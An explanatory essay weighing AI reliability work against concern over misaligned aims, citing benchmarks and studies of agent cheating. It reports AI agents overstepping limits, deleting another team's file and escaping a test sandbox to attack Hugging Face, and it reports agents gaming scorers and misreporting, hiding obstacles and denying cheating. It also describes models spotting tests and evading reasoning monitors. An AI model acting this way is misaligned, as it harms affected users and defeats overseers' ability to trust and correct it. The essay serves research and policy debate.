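Engineers who check whether a driverless car stays still with a dummy under it are testing whether it works as intended. Some researchers think such work should come before worries about AI systems too capable to control. Others reply that a capable system can pass ordinary checks while pursuing the wrong aims, so developers who wait for a visible malfunction will act too late. The two sides disagree mainly about whether small warning signs come before serious failures, and whether making a system more reliable also improves its aims.

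### What does it mean for a system to work?

"It works" can mean that a system meets its specification, that it does what its makers intended, or that it does what the people affected by it need. A system can meet its specification without doing what its makers intended, and even if it does what they intended, it may not do what other people need.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where programmers keep files they expect to reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This freed up space, but nobody intended the agent to disrupt another team's work.

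A British check for cheating on English exams gave the government roughly what it wanted but failed many of the people it affected. After the BBC found that some international students were sending other people to take their exams, the testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for impostors. In 2015 it classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office, which wanted to remove cheats, began cancelling visas. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 of them were wrong. Innocent students needed protection from false accusations and got little. The Home Office presumably didn't want to accuse them either, so the system only partly did what even the Home Office intended.

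Raji and colleagues find fault with three similar definitions. A system can meet its vendor's specification without solving the customer's problem, and some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the expectations of everyone affected is so broad a standard that it includes wider questions of AI ethics. By that standard, hardly anyone could object to putting function first, because a system with dangerous aims does not do what people need. People who put function first usually mean only that a product should do the job its seller promises.

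### Products that never worked

Raji and colleagues argue that many AI products don't work, and that critics of AI often overlook this. A debate about whether a benefits formula is fair, for example, may take for granted that the formula calculates something useful. The team examined 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 and sorted the failures into four classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
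| Impossible task | No available data could support the prediction | Software that claims to detect criminality from a face |
| Engineering failure | The design, the construction or a safety feature is inadequate | A smoke detector that a stray wave of the hand could switch off |
| Failure after deployment | Conditions, attackers or users differ from what the designers planned for | Police who searched a face database with unsuitable pictures |
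| Communication failure | The seller misrepresents what the product can do | An "AI" accounting service in which people did most of the work |

In one of the engineering failures, Idaho built a formula in 2011 to limit Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some recipients reported sudden, drastic cuts. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the state had calculated the new limits, it learned only that the method was a trade secret. A court later ordered the state to disclose it. The developers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense, then built the formula from the rest. The officials who heard appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results.

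The case for putting function first is partly practical. When a product works, people still have to weigh its benefits against its harms, and they may disagree about both. But measurements can often settle whether a product works at all, and one that doesn't should not be on the market. American consumer protection law already covers misleading claims about products, so regulators could act against many of these failures without a new AI law.

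Raji and colleagues also called the fear of losing control of AI extremely premature, because a system has to work before it can be dangerous by working too well. That argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because all of their incidents predate ChatGPT and AI agents now carry out long programming tasks. Their collection also includes only failures, so it can't show what share of AI products fail. But Idaho's formula relied on bad records, which a more capable model would not have fixed. AI systems that don't work still receive attention. For example, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the team's classes of failure in its chapter on malfunctions.

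### Ten more years for each extra nine

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who built robots in simple layers, has a rule about how long it takes to make a robot dependable. Brooks estimates that after a laboratory demonstration, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement before it works 99.9% of the time. Each further ten years adds another nine. As a formula, this is roughly:

chance of failure per task = 10^−(2 + years ÷ 10)

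A robot that handles 1,000 parcels a day would therefore fail about once a day after ten years of improvement, and about once every ten days after twenty. Reaching one failure in a billion tasks would take 70 years. Getting a new research idea to the demonstration stage may itself take ten to twenty years, by Brooks's estimate in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*.

Driverless cars are the main example. FlowingData's *irobot founder with a practical view of ai and robotics* (2025) quotes an interview in which Brooks recalls that Ernst Dickmanns had a vehicle driving on the Autobahn at 100 kilometres an hour by 1990. Thirty-five years later, driverless cars still operated only in small areas. Brooks blames the "long tail" of the natural environment, the huge number of situations that are each rare but together common.

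The rule is one engineer's summary of experience, and other technologies may improve faster or slower. A company can also avoid much of the wait by using a robot only where conditions are easy. But the rule is a useful warning against judging a machine by its demonstration. Similarly, Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that people who see an AI system do one task well usually overestimate how well it will do related ones.

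### Proving itself in minor jobs

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a more general reason to concentrate on reliability. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, partly because companies and regulators want evidence before they trust a machine with anything important. A system would have to do minor jobs well before anyone gave it a major one. A machine that took its orders too literally would fail at the minor jobs, so nobody would put it in charge of a factory.

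Both later helped measure how dependable agents had become. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on customer-service and general research tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail about a fifth of the time, to see how much worse the agents did.

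One of the twelve measures is consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because users know what to expect from either. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. They broke fewer rules and judged their own confidence better, but their results still varied from one attempt to the next. The way consistency is measured may explain part of the small gain in reliability. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five is far more useful, but its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5, are also older than today's best.

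### The same easy question, again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) covers newer models. It tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in details such as names, order or layout.

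Each model answered every question six times. A group's score is the chance that four answers to each of its four questions, drawn at random from those six, would all be right. For a question with c right answers out of six, the chance is:

c × (c − 1) × (c − 2) × (c − 3) ÷ 360

With six right answers this equals 1, but a single mistake reduces it to one-third. A group's score is the product of the chances for its four questions.

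The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure, which requires all sixteen answers to a question to be right. If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions, which they often got wrong every time. Engineers can find such mistakes more easily than ones that occur only on some tries.

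About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. More reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with mathematical ones. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

These scores don't show how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent. Individual people got about 91% of the original questions right, but nobody asked them to answer repeatedly.

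The models are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra lost 16.6% of the available marks on the strict measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than four months later, lost 7.6%. But halving a robot's failure rate takes about three years, by Brooks's rule. Answering questions is easier to improve than handling parcels because engineers can repeat a question-answering test thousands of times an hour without wearing out a machine.

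### How often agents cheat

Cheating differs from a mistake such as miscounting coffee mugs, because an agent that cheats has found a way to look successful without doing what the user wanted. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each version five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The build-cache case is one example.

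The rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%. Five of the models show how they compare with the scores on easy questions:

| Model | Easy questions, single try | Easy questions, strict measure | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

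The cheating rates are imprecise. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of the best models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between them and the worst. Even with GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate, a company that ran 1,000 similar tasks a day would see about eight cases of cheating daily.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in the company's simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests where an obstacle such as a missing file blocked their work, the new models more often failed to mention it. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Without those instructions, a user might mistake an incomplete job for a finished one.

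Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a dependable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that a British evaluation also found agents taking unauthorised actions online. NIST, the American standards institute, warns that cheating could become a bigger threat to evaluations if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to cheat.

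### Why some think a malfunction comes too late

The opposing case centers on the possibility that a model may learn to satisfy its developers' checks instead of the purpose behind them, because developers train and select models by results they can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. According to the report, the systems of early 2026 could not yet escape human control but were getting better at the relevant skills.

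In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that more capable agents with the same faulty aims could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

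*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. Slowing development is meant to give researchers time to study the faults of current models before companies build much stronger ones. Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

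Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself. Raji and colleagues had argued that warnings about extremely powerful AI can exaggerate what it can do and so help to sell it. These concerns are good reasons to have outsiders check the companies' claims, but they don't show that the claims are false.

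### Do small failures come first?

If serious failures usually follow smaller ones, developers can learn from the small ones before a serious one happens. Cawley (2026) relays this view in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, an article about Gray Swan's results. Developers have many small failures to learn from. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved. It rates 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, or about 23 mild reports for each severe one.

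Nobody has verified these reports, and an AI model assigned the ratings. People may also report dramatic incidents more readily than dull ones. Above all, the ratio doesn't show that the mild incidents came first or had the same causes as the severe ones. In the warehouse example, an incomplete goal made things better at first, so the early results didn't show that harm would follow.

The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. It was a warning that came before any catastrophe, but it also exposed a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect customers to try a system in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. These agents did harm while their developer was still testing them and no customer had given them a job, so cautious customers could not have prevented it.

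Noticing a small failure may not be enough to stop the next one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who catches one cheat may also have to remove it from the record before other agents see it.

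So small warnings do occur, at least for misbehaviour that people can currently detect. They help only if developers have time to understand them and fix the cause before agents become much more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow spread of AI to provide that time. Amodei thinks AI is improving too fast for that, and wants the law to give developers the time they need.

### Does reliability work also improve a system's aims?

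Some work on reliability probably should come first. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. Vaid found that cheating also carries over between tasks. Agents were moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. If cheating spreads this way, tests that leave less room for it should also prevent some of the worse behaviour.

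But a model can become more dependable without having better goals. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and accurate in estimating its chances of success while pursuing goals that its user doesn't share. The results for current models fit this. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have fairly similar strict scores on easy questions, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats about fifteen times as often. GPT-6.2 Astra does best on both tests, yet Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its low cheating rate is good news, but would be more convincing if the model couldn't tell it was being tested.

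It matters how developers make a model more reliable. Correcting a faulty test removes the reward for cheating, but penalising the signs of cheating can teach a model to hide them, as Google's training accident showed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers one way to tell whether a model is cheating less or just hiding it. It plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Researchers can then warn the agent about some kinds of cheating and see whether it also avoids kinds the warning did not mention.

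Which work should come first depends on what a system could do if its aims were wrong. Idaho's formula had no aims, and checking its data and giving people a proper appeal would have prevented most of the harm. An agent that can break into other companies' computers needs both kinds of work before its developer starts testing it, because it could do harm during the test.
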